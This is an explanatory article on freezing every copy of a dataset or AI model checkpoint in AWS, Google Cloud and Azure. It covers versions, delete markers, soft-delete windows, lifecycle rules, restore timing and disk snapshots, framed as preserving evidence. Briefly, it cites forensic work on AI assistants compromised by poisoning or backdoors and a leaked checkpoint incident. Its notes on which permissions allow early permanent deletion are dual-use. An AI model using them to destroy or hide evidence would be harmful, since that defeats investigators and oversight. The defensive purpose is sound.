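# Snapshots, backups, replicas and soft-delete windows in cloud storage: how to freeze every copy of a dataset or model checkpoint

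## How cloud storage works and why one dataset has many copies

Cloud storage is data storage that customers rent from a provider and use over the internet. The provider owns the buildings, machines and disks, and customers send commands to save, fetch or delete files. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

A file in cloud storage usually has several copies. The provider duplicates it to protect against disk failure, the customer's settings create more copies to protect against mistakes, and people download it. These copies are usually helpful, but they make it harder to take a dataset or AI model out of use without destroying it. Someone might need to do this if the data turned out to be stolen, or if the model did something that investigators will want to explain. Freezing data here means making every known copy unusable and unalterable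 while keeping it intact.

### Objects, disks and shared files

AWS's *What's the Difference Between Block, Object, and File Storage?* compares the three main forms of storage that providers sell. Object storage keeps each file whole, as an "object", with metadata such as its size and creation date. Customers find objects by name in a container called a bucket, which has no true folders. Block storage behaves like a disk plugged into a computer. It divides data into numbered blocks of equal size, from a few kilobytes to several megabytes, and a machine can rewrite one block without changing the others. File storage organizes files in a tree of folders that many machines can open at the same time.

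The providers use different names for much the same things:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object storage | S3 | Cloud Storage | Blob Storage |
| Container for objects | bucket | bucket | container |
| Block (disk) storage | Elastic Block Store | Persistent Disk | managed disks |
| File storage | Elastic File System, FSx | Filestore | Azure Files |
| Unit of ownership | account | project | subscription, holding storage accounts |

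A large dataset can easily end up in all three forms of storage. A team might keep the raw files in a bucket, copy them to the training machine's disk, and put a cleaned version on a shared file system for colleagues. The team then has a copy in each place, and each form of storage has its own ways of duplicating the data it holds.

### Regions, accounts and two kinds of command

Every bucket or disk has a location. A region is a geographic area where the provider runs one or more data centres. Large regions contain several "availability zones", which are data centres or groups of them with separate power and networking. In AWS, these zones are many kilometres apart but within 100 km of each other, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*. Some of Google's buckets span two or more regions under a single name.

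Every bucket or disk also belongs to an account in AWS, a project in Google Cloud or a subscription in Azure. An administrator's powers generally stop at the boundary of that unit, so a partner's administrators control any copy in the partner's account. Some commands act on the whole unit at once. For example, according to Google Cloud's description of how it deletes data, deleting a project counts as a request to delete everything in it. Within a subscription, Azure also groups buckets and file shares into storage accounts, each with common settings.

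Cloud storage commands act on either the control plane or the data plane, and a freeze can fail if it blocks only one kind. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the machinery for managing resources, such as creating a bucket. The data plane does the service's everyday work, such as storing or retrieving an object in that bucket.

People with the right permissions can still read, change and delete the data in an Azure storage account after an administrator places a "read-only" lock on it. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* warns that these locks apply only to the control plane. For example, Azure has two commands for deleting a shared folder, and the lock blocks the control-plane command but not the data-plane command.

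The control plane is also the more likely of the two to fail because it has more components. According to an article on AWS re:Post, Amazon's site for customer questions and guidance, changes to S3 replication and lifecycle rules (standing instructions that move or delete data at a given age) partly depend on one region in the eastern United States. An outage there could delay a freeze of data stored on another continent.

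### Redundancy inside the service

The copies fall into three groups, depending on who can reach them. The first is the redundant copies that the service maintains for itself, which customers cannot address. The second is the copies that customers can see and control, such as old versions and backups. The third is whatever people have exported from the service.

Disks fail often, and the simplest remedy is for the storage service to keep several copies of everything. Azure always keeps three copies in the primary region and confirms a write only after all three are in place. According to Microsoft's guide to storage redundancy, a customer who pays for protection against the loss of a region gets three more copies in a second region. The service then holds six full copies of each object, though the customer sees only one name.

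Full copies are expensive, so large services also use erasure coding, in which the service splits an object into fragments and computes a few extra ones that it can use to rebuild lost fragments. For example, the service might split the eight-bit object 10110110 into two halves, 1011 and 0110. It then compares the halves bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives a third fragment, 1101. It stores each fragment on a different disk. If the disk holding 1011 fails, the service compares 0110 and 1101 in the same way to recover 1011. Any two of the three fragments are enough to rebuild the object. The three fragments take up 12 bits in total, while two full copies would take up 16.

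Real systems do this with more fragments. *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3* (Warfield, 2023) describes the general form that Amazon uses. The service splits an object into *k* fragments, computes *m* extra ones, and can read the object as long as any *k* of the *k + m* remain. *Resiliency, Durability, and Availability*, from the storage company Backblaze, describes 17 data fragments and 3 computed ones, spread over 20 machines in 20 cabinets. Any three machines can fail without data loss, and the computed fragments add about 18% to the space used. Surviving three failures with whole copies would take four copies, or 300% extra space.

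None of this gives the customer a separate copy to freeze. The fragment 1101 has no name or permissions of its own, and the customer can't fetch it directly. When the customer requests the object, the service assembles it from whichever fragments are available. If an administrator withdraws permission to read the object, all its fragments become inaccessible too. The fragments don't protect against deletion, because the service applies the deletion to all of them.

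A freeze has to keep the object's content unchanged, wherever the service stores its fragments. Pinning the fragments in place would not make sense, because the service rewrites them as part of normal operation. Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability* explains that the service regularly rechecks checksums (short codes computed from the data, which reveal corruption) and repairs damage using the redundant pieces.

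Google also backs up whole storage systems so it can recover from a disaster. These backups belong to the inner layer too, since they exist for Google's use and not for customers' requests. Deleted data can remain in them, and Google Cloud allows itself about 180 days to clear it from all its systems. An investigator shouldn't count on having that long, because Google can destroy the encryption key for deleted data much earlier, making whatever remains on the disks or in the backups unreadable.

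In Azure, nobody can normally read the copies in the second region unless the first region fails and the customer switches over. But a customer can turn on read access to the second region, which gives the data a second web address with "-secondary" added to the account name. The same access keys open both addresses, so anyone blocking such an account has to check that the block covers both.

### Copies the customer controls, and copies that leave

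Internal redundancy does not protect against human error, because a storage service carries out a mistaken delete the same way as an intended one. *How Cloud Storage delivers 11 nines of durability* (Noer and Moulton, 2021), written by two Google employees, describes a service designed to lose at most one object in a hundred billion per year, and names accidental deletion by users and administrators as the most common cause of data loss.

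So providers also offer copies that the customer switches on, pays for and can usually list. Versions are earlier states of an object that the service keeps when someone overwrites or deletes it. Soft delete holds deleted data for a set period so the owner can restore it. A snapshot records a disk or file system as it stood at one moment. A backup is a copy kept for recovery under its own schedule. A replica is a copy that the service makes automatically in another bucket or region.

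Engineers use "replica" both for the internal copies described in the previous section and for copies that have their own address and settings. When a Google customer replicates one bucket to another, for example, the two buckets are independent, and the second may belong to a vendor or partner. Each bucket has its own access rules and encryption, so closing the first doesn't close the second.

Most of the work in a freeze is handling copies of this kind. Each one needs a separate decision, and several have an expiry date that somebody set long ago to save money.

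Other copies have left the service altogether, some of them as deliberate backups. Noer and Moulton point out that an intruder who takes over an account can attack everything in it, and they suggest keeping a backup in another region or cloud, on the customer's own premises, or on tape or disk with no network connection. Some copies are made more casually, such as a file an engineer downloaded to a laptop to try something. Commands to the original provider don't affect an exported copy, so freezing it requires a request to whoever holds it, or a legal order.

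Suppose a team saves a file to a bucket, overwrites it once with versioning on, and replicates both versions to a second region. The team also copies the current file to a disk, the service takes a nightly snapshot of that disk, and a colleague downloads the file. After one night, there are seven copies to freeze: two versions in each of the two buckets, one copy on the disk, one in the snapshot and one on a laptop. This total excludes the fragments, which don't need to be counted.

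### Checkpoints, and why investigators want them

Most of what follows applies to any data, but the stakes are higher for AI models. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model. It contains the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. A checkpoint saved during training usually also contains the optimizer state, the extra values that the training program uses to resume where it stopped. A checkpoint is stored as one or more large files, which the storage service duplicates like any others.

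Anyone who can read those files can generally run the model, which is a reason to block access. But the files are worth keeping because they may explain what went wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a planted instruction, a corrupted reference database or a change of model. The firm has its logs, while an outside regulator sees only the assistant's answers. Only the party with the weights and training records can compare the model before and after an update, examine its internal activity, or search it for a hidden backdoor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators without that access are much less confident in their conclusions.

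Such questions can also come up months later. In January 2026, an early checkpoint of the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside parties' systems during a security test. Nobody noticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. As the title indicates, records of the model's conversations were enough to discover the incident. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with an initial term of eight weeks. But to rerun the exact model from January, an investigator would need that checkpoint to have survived seven months of routine clean-up and to remain available throughout the inquiry.

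### Three tests of a freeze

A freeze has to pass three tests:

1. The people carrying it out have found every copy.
2. Nobody can use any copy, apart from investigators with authority to examine it.
3. No copy can change or expire.

The law often requires less. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, defines preservation as keeping stored data safe from modification, deterioration or deletion, which is the third test. The report adds that preserved data need not necessarily be "frozen", meaning inaccessible, and that legitimate users may continue to use it. A company can therefore comply fully with a preservation order while keeping the model in service.

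The two obvious reactions to a dangerous file each fail one of the tests. Suppose a company learns that one of its checkpoints can help people write malicious software, and an administrator deletes it. Staff can no longer load the file, but if the bucket has soft delete switched on, the service keeps the checkpoint for a set period and then erases it permanently. Deletion therefore fails the third test. It is also a weak answer to the second, because anyone with permission to restore deleted files can bring the checkpoint back until that period ends.

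A more careful administrator might set a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting the file before a stated date. This preserves the evidence but doesn't change read permissions, so everyone who could already download the checkpoint can still download and run it, and the second test fails. Each download also creates a copy outside the service, where the lock does not apply, so the search for copies has to start again.

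## Overwriting and deleting files: versions, delete markers and soft-delete windows

A delete command can destroy a file immediately, hide it, or schedule it for permanent deletion days or months later, depending on how the owner has configured the bucket. Anyone trying to freeze a deleted file needs to know which of these has happened to it.

Suppose a team uploads a checkpoint called model.bin on Monday, overwrites it with a newer checkpoint on Tuesday, and deletes the file on Wednesday. On Thursday, somebody realises that Monday's checkpoint is evidence.

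### A plain bucket

Object storage doesn't edit files in place. When a user changes an object, the service writes a complete new object and deletes the earlier one, according to Google Cloud's *Soft Delete*. In a bucket with no protection switched on, overwriting Monday's checkpoint with Tuesday's therefore deletes Monday's. Wednesday's delete command then removes Tuesday's checkpoint, so by Thursday the team has nothing to restore.

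New buckets on Amazon's S3 have versioning off by default, according to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*. Microsoft's *Choosing between blob soft delete and blob versioning* says that Azure also has versioning and soft delete for objects off by default. Google switched soft delete on for all new and existing buckets in March 2024. So a team that kept the defaults could still recover both checkpoints from Google on Thursday, but neither from S3 or Azure.

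Some storage doesn't offer versioning. AWS doesn't support it in directory buckets, a type of S3 bucket designed for fast access. Azure doesn't support it in accounts with a "hierarchical namespace", which arrange objects in real folders and serve as data lakes for large datasets.

### The same file in a versioned bucket

In S3, with versioning on, the week goes like this:

1. On Monday, S3 stores the upload and gives it a version ID, say 111111. (Real IDs are long strings of random-looking characters.)
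2. On Tuesday, S3 stores the new checkpoint as version 121212, which becomes the current version. Version 111111 stays in the bucket as a "noncurrent" version. Each version is a whole object and not a list of changes, so the bucket now holds two full checkpoints.
3. On Wednesday, the team sends a simple delete, meaning one that names the file but no version. S3 removes nothing. It adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder with its own version ID, which becomes the current version.
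4. On Thursday, a request for model.bin returns a "404 Not Found" error, but anyone with the right permissions can still download either checkpoint by giving its version ID.

To destroy a checkpoint, someone has to send a delete command that includes its version ID. S3 then permanently removes that version without adding a delete marker, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*. Owners can require two forms of authentication to delete a version or change the versioning setting.

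The error message on Thursday could lead the people carrying out a freeze to think that the checkpoint no longer exists. An ordinary listing of the bucket also leaves it out, so they have to request a list of versions. The delete marker is also useful evidence of when the deletion happened. If an investigator requests the marker by its version ID, the reply includes the time S3 created it, as AWS's *Working with delete markers* describes. Deleting the marker would make Tuesday's checkpoint current again, but it would also remove this record from the bucket.

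Some delete markers replace data. Objects uploaded before the owner turned versioning on have the version ID "null". If the owner later suspends versioning, a simple delete removes the null version and puts a marker with a null ID in its place, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*. If there was no null version, S3 only adds the marker. So if an investigator finds a marker with a null ID, some content may be gone for good.

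Google doesn't use delete markers. Every upload gets a "generation number", whether or not versioning is on, and a deleted object simply becomes noncurrent. After Wednesday, the bucket holds two noncurrent versions of model.bin and no live one. Google Cloud's *Object Versioning* describes three details that matter for a freeze:

- A delete command that gives the live version's generation number bypasses the noncurrent stage. Google then deletes the object permanently, unless soft delete is on.
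- A noncurrent version keeps its own access list, which can differ from the live version's. Blocking people from the live file might leave last month's version open to them.
- Google keeps only the latest metadata for each version. If someone changes a label on a file, the old label is lost even though the file itself hasn't changed.

Azure calls objects "blobs", and account owners switch versioning on for a whole storage account. Each version ID is the time of the update, so a list of versions is also a history of the file. Deleting a blob turns its current version into a "previous version" and leaves no current one. Unlike Google, Azure also saves a new version when someone changes an object's metadata. Microsoft's *Blob versioning* says that deleting a previous version takes a separate permission. Of Azure's standard roles, "Storage Blob Data Contributor" can delete the current version,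 but deleting previous ones takes "Storage Blob Data Owner". An ordinary engineer may therefore be able to hide a checkpoint but not destroy it.

With versioning on, the three services handle the main commands as follows:

| Command | S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | Old version becomes noncurrent | Old version becomes noncurrent | Old version becomes a previous version |
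| Delete, naming no version | S3 adds a delete marker and keeps every version | Live version becomes noncurrent | Current version becomes a previous version |
| Delete, naming an old version | Permanent | Permanent, or soft-deleted if soft delete is on | Permanent, or soft-deleted if soft delete is on |

Turning on versioning during an emergency protects the data from then on, but doesn't restore anything already overwritten. It also doesn't take full effect immediately, so AWS advises waiting 15 minutes after first enabling it before writing or deleting anything in the bucket, and Google Cloud advises waiting at least 30 seconds.

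### Lifecycle rules that expire old versions

Providers charge for storing old versions, so a team that overwrites a large checkpoint in S3 every day pays for every version. To limit this cost, providers encourage customers to set lifecycle rules that delete old versions automatically. These rules keep running during an investigation unless someone stops them.

S3 has separate expiration rules for current and noncurrent versions. In a versioned bucket, expiring a current version only adds a delete marker, while expiring a noncurrent version permanently deletes it.

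AWS's *Lifecycle configuration elements* gives an example in which a rule deletes versions five days after they become noncurrent. If someone deletes a photo at 11:30 on 2 January, the five days end at 11:30 on 7 January. S3 rounds this up to the next midnight (UTC), so the photo becomes eligible for permanent deletion at the start of 8 January. The owner can also set the rule to keep the newest noncurrent versions, from 1 to 100 of them, regardless of age. S3 then deletes only versions that exceed both limits.

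The date from which a service counts can matter more than the number of days in the rule. S3 counts from when a newer version or delete marker replaced the old version. Google's "age" condition counts from when the object was first written, even after it becomes noncurrent. Google Cloud's *Object Lifecycle Management* gives the example of a deletion rule with a 180-day age limit and a live object that is already 200 days old. The rule first makes the object noncurrent, but the object's age doesn't restart, so the same rule soon deletes the noncurrent version too. Owners who want a grace period can instead use a condition that counts the days since the object became noncurrent.

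Azure's lifecycle rules for previous versions measure a version's age from its creation, according to Microsoft's *Lifecycle management policies that delete blobs*. The database company SingleStore tested this in August 2024 and found that Azure had deleted its old versions on that basis. SingleStore's *Lessons Learned From Using Azure Versioning and Soft-Delete* warns that this can cause data loss or give people false confidence that they can recover their files.

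Suppose a checkpoint is 400 days old, the rule deletes old versions after 365 days, and someone overwrites the file today. S3 would keep the old checkpoint for another year, but Azure could delete it the next time the rule runs.

Blocking access doesn't stop these deletions. AWS's *Expiring objects* warns that lifecycle rules keep working even if the bucket's policy denies every action to everyone. An administrator who locks all the staff out of a bucket to preserve evidence could still lose it to a lifecycle rule.

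So somebody has to disable the rules themselves. Changes to S3's rules can take up to 15 minutes to apply. If a rule selects objects by tag, removing the tag from an object works faster, because S3 checks tags again just before it deletes anything. Google can take up to 24 hours to apply a change, and may go on deleting objects under the old rules in the meantime. Microsoft also says up to 24 hours for Azure. If a version has only a few hours left on Google or Azure, copying it elsewhere or placing a hold on it is safer than editing the rule.

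If a version is already gone, Google's usage logs can show whether a lifecycle rule deleted it. They record such deletions under the name "GCS Lifecycle Management".

### Soft delete on Google Cloud Storage

Versioning keeps old data readable for as long as the owner wants. Soft delete makes deleted data unreadable and keeps it for a fixed period. On Google Cloud Storage it works like this:

1. A person, a program or a lifecycle rule deletes or overwrites an object.
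2. The service puts the object into a soft-deleted state. It disappears from ordinary listings, and nobody can read or change it.
3. For a set period, people with the right permissions can list the object or restore it. Nothing else is possible.
4. When the period ends, the service deletes the object permanently.

The soft-delete period is seven days by default, according to Google Cloud. Owners can set it to anything from 7 to 90 days, or to 0, which turns soft delete off. A change can take up to 30 seconds to apply, so a file deleted ten seconds after an administrator turns soft delete on may be lost.

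Lengthening the soft-delete window doesn't extend it for files that have already been deleted. Suppose a file enters soft delete on 1 June with a seven-day window, and on 5 June an investigator raises the window to 90 days. The file still expires on 8 June. The same rule protects evidence, because an employee who sets the window to 0 on 5 June can't make the file expire sooner. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that nobody can permanently delete a soft-deleted object early. Lifecycle rules can't delete it early either. The main exception is deleting the whole project, after which soft delete can't recover anything in it.

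A soft-deleted checkpoint is nearly frozen during the window, because nobody can alter it and nobody can run it without restoring it first. Restoring it requires the permissions listed in Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted objects*, which are part of the "Storage Admin" role. Holders of that role can also change the bucket's soft-delete settings, according to Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies*. Removing the role from everyone except the people running the freeze would eliminate much of the remaining risk that someone uses the checkpoint, but the checkpoint would still be permanently deleted when the window ends.

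When a bucket has both versioning and soft delete, a deleted file goes through two stages. Wednesday's simple delete makes model.bin noncurrent, and it stays readable indefinitely unless a lifecycle rule applies. The soft-delete window begins only when a person or a rule deletes the noncurrent version. An investigator needs to check which stage each version has reached, because noncurrent versions may still be usable while soft-deleted ones are about to expire.

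Google also soft-deletes whole buckets. The objects inside survive, but nobody can list or restore them until someone restores the bucket. If an administrator restores the bucket from the command line, it comes back with no live objects, and the administrator has to restore the soft-deleted objects separately.

Soft delete doesn't protect unfinished multipart uploads. Programs often send a large file in parts, which the service joins into an object at the end. If someone cancels the upload before then, Google deletes the parts permanently. A checkpoint still uploading when an incident began could be lost this way. S3 has a similar risk, because owners can set a rule that cancels uploads still unfinished after a given number of days.

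Many owners also turn soft delete off to save money, especially for temporary files. In *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, Noer and Roth (2024), both Google employees, point out that an object deleted after one hour is billed for an hour of storage plus seven days of soft delete. They estimate that deleting 100,000 GB in a month, at two cents per GB per month, adds about $460 to the bill with a seven-day window. They also provide a command that turns soft delete off for every bucket in an organisation.

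Soft delete becomes expensive when a training run saves a large checkpoint every few hours and deletes the one before it. Intermediate checkpoints may therefore be less likely to have soft delete than finished models, although investigators might need them just as much.

### Azure's windows, and what S3 offers instead

Azure has separate soft-delete settings for objects and for containers, its name for buckets. The window for objects can last from 1 to 365 days, according to Microsoft. As on Google, nobody can read a soft-deleted object before restoring it, and changing the window affects only later deletions. When someone overwrites an object, Azure keeps its earlier state as a hidden, soft-deleted copy. Azure's resource logs don't record the creation of this copy.

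The soft-delete window for containers also runs from 1 to 365 days, with a default of seven, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers*. Microsoft (2021) announced that container soft delete would be on by default for new accounts created through Azure's website.

Neither setting can replace the other, because soft delete for objects can't restore the contents of a deleted container and container soft delete can't restore a single deleted file. Azure can restore a container only under its original name, so it can't restore the old container if someone has since created a new one with that name. People should therefore avoid reusing container names during an investigation.

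Azure's protection for objects has more gaps than Google's:

- In accounts with a hierarchical namespace, soft delete covers deletions but not overwrites.
- If someone overwrites an object in the archive tier, Azure's cheapest storage for rarely used data, the old content is lost permanently.
- Azure has several types of blob. If versioning is off and someone uploads a different type of blob under the name of a soft-deleted one, Azure permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data under that name.
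- An owner can allow users to delete some soft-deleted data early. Deeksha_S_A (2024), in *Permanent Delete of Soft deleted Snapshot and Versions*, describes this optional setting, which covers soft-deleted versions and the read-only copies of objects that Azure calls snapshots.

The last of these settings makes an Azure window less reliable than a Google one. Someone carrying out a freeze should check early whether it is on, because a person with sufficient access could use it to destroy the evidence that day.

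S3 has no soft-delete window for objects. The nearest equivalent is versioning combined with a lifecycle rule that deletes noncurrent versions after, say, 30 days. This gives the owner 30 days to reverse a mistake. Unlike with a true soft-delete window, anyone with permission can read the old versions during that time, and anyone with permission to delete versions can destroy them immediately.

S3 gives investigators one advantage, because its lifecycle rules apply to objects already in a bucket as well as to new ones. If an administrator disables the rule on day 29, the versions that were about to expire will stay, provided the change takes effect in time. On Google or Azure, an administrator who finds a soft-deleted file with one day left has to restore it to keep it.

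| | Google soft delete | Azure soft delete (objects) | Azure soft delete (containers) | S3 versioning with an expiry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On, 7 days | Off | 7 days when enabled | Off |
| Range | 7 to 90 days | 1 to 365 days | 1 to 365 days | Set by the owner in days |
| Does extending it save data already deleted? | No | No | No | Yes |

### How late a restore can start

A restore has to finish before the soft-delete window closes, so the deadline for starting one is earlier than the expiry date. For a large dataset, it can be several days earlier.

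Google has given an approximate restore rate of 10 million objects an hour. At that rate, a billion objects take 100 hours. A seven-day window is 168 hours long, so the team has 68 hours to start the restore. If someone deletes the dataset at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the restore has to begin by 2 p.m. on Monday. Google also warns that a bulk restore can take an hour or more to begin, so the safe deadline for requesting it is 1 p.m. or earlier.

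In general, the time available is the length of the window, minus the number of objects divided by the hourly rate, minus any delay before the restore begins. Leaving out that delay, the deadlines are:

| Objects to restore | Time needed | Latest start, 7-day window | Latest start, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 hour | 167 hours after deletion | 719 hours after deletion |
| 100 million | 10 hours | 158 hours | 710 hours |
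| 1 billion | 100 hours | 68 hours | 620 hours |
| 2 billion | 200 hours | Too late from the start | 520 hours |

The rate may be out of date, and the answer depends heavily on it. Google published the rate when it launched soft delete in 2024, and it was still on the page in May 2026, but Google's current technical documentation gives no rate. At 5 million objects an hour, restoring a billion would take 200 hours, longer than the default seven-day window. Below about 6 million an hour, a team with that window would lose some of the data even if it started immediately.

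It would be sensible to treat 10 million as a rough guide and measure the actual speed during the restore. Google reports how many objects each bulk restore has recovered, skipped and failed to recover.

The calculation also assumes that all the deletions happened at the same time. If a script took two days to delete the dataset, the first objects will expire two days before the last, so the team should count from the first deletion. A bulk restore can select objects by when they were deleted, so the team can begin with those closest to expiry.

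A model checkpoint usually has far fewer files than a dataset, so the number of objects is rarely a problem. The team can restore the files individually by name, which avoids the wait for a bulk restore to begin. Noticing the deletion and deciding what to do will probably take up most of the seven-day window.

### What a restore changes

Restoring a soft-deleted object on Google creates a new live copy in the same bucket, and the soft-deleted original remains until its existing expiry date. According to Google Cloud's *Objects* reference page, the copy gets a new generation number and its creation time is the time of the restore. Its fields for deletion time and expiry time are blank.

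Suppose a team writes a checkpoint on 3 March, deletes it on 1 June and restores it on 6 June. The soft-deleted original expires on 8 June, leaving only the copy dated 6 June. That copy's standard dates don't show that the checkpoint existed in March or that anyone deleted it. If the incident under investigation took place in May, the checkpoint would appear to have been created afterwards. An investigator should therefore save the full listing of soft-deleted objects, with their dates and generation numbers, before restoring anything, or at least before the originals expire.

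Lifecycle rules based on age also count from the new creation date. If the bucket has a rule that deletes objects after 30 days, it will delete the restored copy in early July unless someone disables it.

A bulk restore can also recover the wrong version. If several deleted versions of a file match the request, Google restores only the latest. Suppose the bucket holding model.bin had soft delete but no versioning, so that Monday's and Tuesday's checkpoints were both soft-deleted. A bulk restore on Thursday would bring back Tuesday's checkpoint, but Monday's, the one the investigators want, would stay soft-deleted until it expired. They could restore Monday's by giving its generation number.

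The investigators could also use an option that restores every version in turn. Google Cloud says that in a bucket without versioning, each restored version replaces the one before it, so only the last stays live and the service soft-deletes the others again. Those copies should then get a new soft-delete window under the bucket's current setting, so raising the window to 90 days before restoring would give the investigators more time.

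By default, a bulk restore won't overwrite a new file uploaded under the same name, so the old file stays soft-deleted. In buckets where each object can have its own access list, the restored copy gets the bucket's default list unless the administrator asks to keep the original. A checkpoint that only three people could open might then become readable by the whole team, so the administrator should check the default list before restoring.

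Azure's restore command returns an object to its state at the time of deletion. In an account with versioning, it restores all of an object's soft-deleted versions and can't restore just one. None becomes the current version, so the file still looks deleted to anyone who requests it by name, but people with permission to read old versions can open all the restored ones.

On S3, an investigator can download a noncurrent version by its ID without restoring it or changing the bucket. If the old version has to become current again, AWS recommends copying it rather than deleting the newer one, because the lifecycle system might not register the deletion straight away and could permanently remove the old version in the meantime.

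## Disk snapshots and managed backups

Versioning and soft delete protect objects in buckets, but virtual disks, where people train models and run databases, rely on snapshots and backups. When a program overwrites a file on a disk, the old contents are usually lost unless an earlier snapshot or backup includes them. Teams often schedule these daily, so a checkpoint that spent a month on a disk may be in dozens of them.

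### How an incremental snapshot is built

Copying the whole disk for every snapshot would be slow and expensive, so providers make most snapshots incremental. The first snapshot contains all the data on the disk. Each later one stores only the blocks that have changed since the previous snapshot and refers to earlier snapshots for the rest. AWS uses 512 KiB blocks. Restoring any snapshot still produces the complete disk, because the service follows the references to collect the blocks.

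AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* gives an example of a disk with 10 GiB of data and three snapshots, which take up 10, 4 and 2 GiB. (A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.) Here is a variation with the same sizes, in which the disk has ten parts of 1 GiB each:

1. On Monday, snapshot A stores all ten parts.
2. By Tuesday, parts 1 to 4 have changed. Snapshot B stores the new contents of those four parts and refers to A for parts 5 to 10.
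3. By Wednesday, parts 4 and 5 have changed. Snapshot C stores those two parts. It refers to B for parts 1 to 3 and to A for parts 6 to 10.

The three snapshots take up 16 GiB, while three full copies would take up 30. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* explains that the service erases a block only when no remaining snapshot refers to it. Deleting snapshots therefore has these effects:

| Deleted | Contents the service erases | Contents it keeps for the remaining snapshots |
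|---|---|---|
| A only | Monday's parts 1 to 4 (4 GiB) | Monday's parts 5 to 10 (6 GiB) |
| B only | Tuesday's part 4 (1 GiB) | Tuesday's parts 1 to 3 (3 GiB) |
| A and B | Monday's parts 1 to 5 and Tuesday's part 4 (6 GiB) | Monday's parts 6 to 10 and Tuesday's parts 1 to 3 (8 GiB) |

Deleting A doesn't damage B or C, and C still restores the whole of Wednesday's disk after A and B are gone. But people can wrongly conclude from this that they have kept the evidence. If part 4 holds a checkpoint that the training program overwrites every day, each snapshot holds a different checkpoint, and deleting B permanently destroys Tuesday's, even though A and C still work.

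Suppose the checkpoint is in part 8, which never changed. Only snapshot A stores it, but somebody could recover it from any of the three snapshots, and deleting A would not remove it. Google Cloud advises customers who want to be sure their data is erased to delete all the snapshots. In a freeze, every snapshot made while the checkpoint was on the disk counts as a copy, however little space the snapshot takes up.

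The reported size of a snapshot can mislead investigators. On Google Cloud, a snapshot has a size of zero if nothing on the disk changed since the previous one, but it still restores the full disk. When someone deletes a snapshot, Google moves any blocks that later snapshots need into the next one, which makes that snapshot larger, so sudden growth in an old snapshot is not necessarily a sign of tampering.

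Snapshots can also contain deleted files, because deleting a file often leaves its blocks on the disk. Google's snapshots include every block that a program has written to, unless the file system has "discarded" it (reported it as unused). Google recommends discarding unused blocks regularly to keep snapshots small. During an investigation, it would be better to switch this off until somebody has taken a snapshot, because the blocks may hold a deleted checkpoint.

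### Data in memory, and several disks at once

A snapshot is "crash-consistent" if it contains every write that the disk had completed when the snapshot was taken. It resembles the disk of a computer that has just lost power. AWS's *Create Amazon EBS snapshots* warns that a snapshot leaves out data that applications or the operating system still hold in memory.

Checkpoints are large and take time to save, so a disk snapshot may be taken before a save finishes. If only 25 GB of a 40 GB checkpoint has reached the disk, the snapshot will contain an incomplete file that probably won't load. The snapshot will also miss anything the model has learned since the last checkpoint, because those weights exist only in the memory of the training machines.

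The simplest remedy is to let the program finish saving, have the operating system write its cached data to the disk, and then make the snapshot. Some tools, including one from AWS for Windows machines, coordinate this with the software to produce an "application-consistent" snapshot. Shutting the machine down normally also completes the writes, but it clears the memory, which investigators may want to copy first.

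An AWS snapshot captures a disk as it was at the moment of the request, even though copying the data can take several hours and people can keep using the disk in the meantime. On Azure's fastest disk types, nobody can restore from a snapshot until the copying finishes, according to Microsoft's *Create an incremental snapshot for managed disks*. Anyone running a freeze should wait until the service reports the snapshot complete before doing anything to the original disk.

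Large datasets often need several disks. A common arrangement called striping spreads each file over all the disks so the machine can read it faster. Suppose an engineer makes snapshots of four striped disks one at a time, a minute apart. Because the snapshots come from different moments, they may not fit together if a program writes to the disks during those three minutes.

Engineers on AWS used to have to pause all writes or stop the machine while they took snapshots of its disks. AWS (2019) then introduced a single command that captures the disks attached to a machine at the same instant. It handles up to 128 disks, according to AWS's *Create multi-volume EBS snapshots from an EC2 instance*, and if one snapshot fails, AWS marks the whole set as failed. According to Microsoft, Azure's equivalent, a "restore point", also captures a machine's disks at one point in time.

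These sets still need checking because both AWS and Azure let the user leave disks out, so a set might be missing the disk that holds the data. AWS also lets people delete one snapshot from a completed set, which could make a striped dataset unreadable. The AWS command covers only one machine, so a training run spread over 50 machines needs 50 commands, and the only way to get a consistent snapshot of the whole run is to pause it first.

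### Shared snapshots, machine images and vaults

Nobody can edit the data in a Google snapshot, and restoring one creates a new disk without changing the snapshot. A snapshot is therefore good evidence for as long as it lasts. But anyone with the right permissions can restore it to a disk and load the model from there, so making a snapshot doesn't take a checkpoint out of use.

The people with those permissions may work somewhere else. Customers can share AWS snapshots with other accounts and copy them to other accounts and regions, according to AWS's *Deep dive Protect mission critical workloads with Amazon EBS* (2022). If the owner deletes a shared snapshot, every account loses access to it, so a careless deletion could also deprive an outside investigator of evidence. A copy in another account survives the deletion, but the original owner can't block it.

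By default, people with permission can use a Google snapshot to create a disk in any region, regardless of where the snapshot is stored. Azure can also issue a web link for downloading a snapshot's data. Whoever is freezing the copies has to find and cancel any such links and check who can create disks.

People can also overlook machine images, which are templates for starting new virtual machines and can include data from the original machine's disks. According to Google Cloud's *Data protection options for disks and instances*, a Google machine image stores the machine's configuration, its permissions and a crash-consistent copy of every attached disk. If one of those disks held a checkpoint, anybody who starts a machine from the image gets the checkpoint too.

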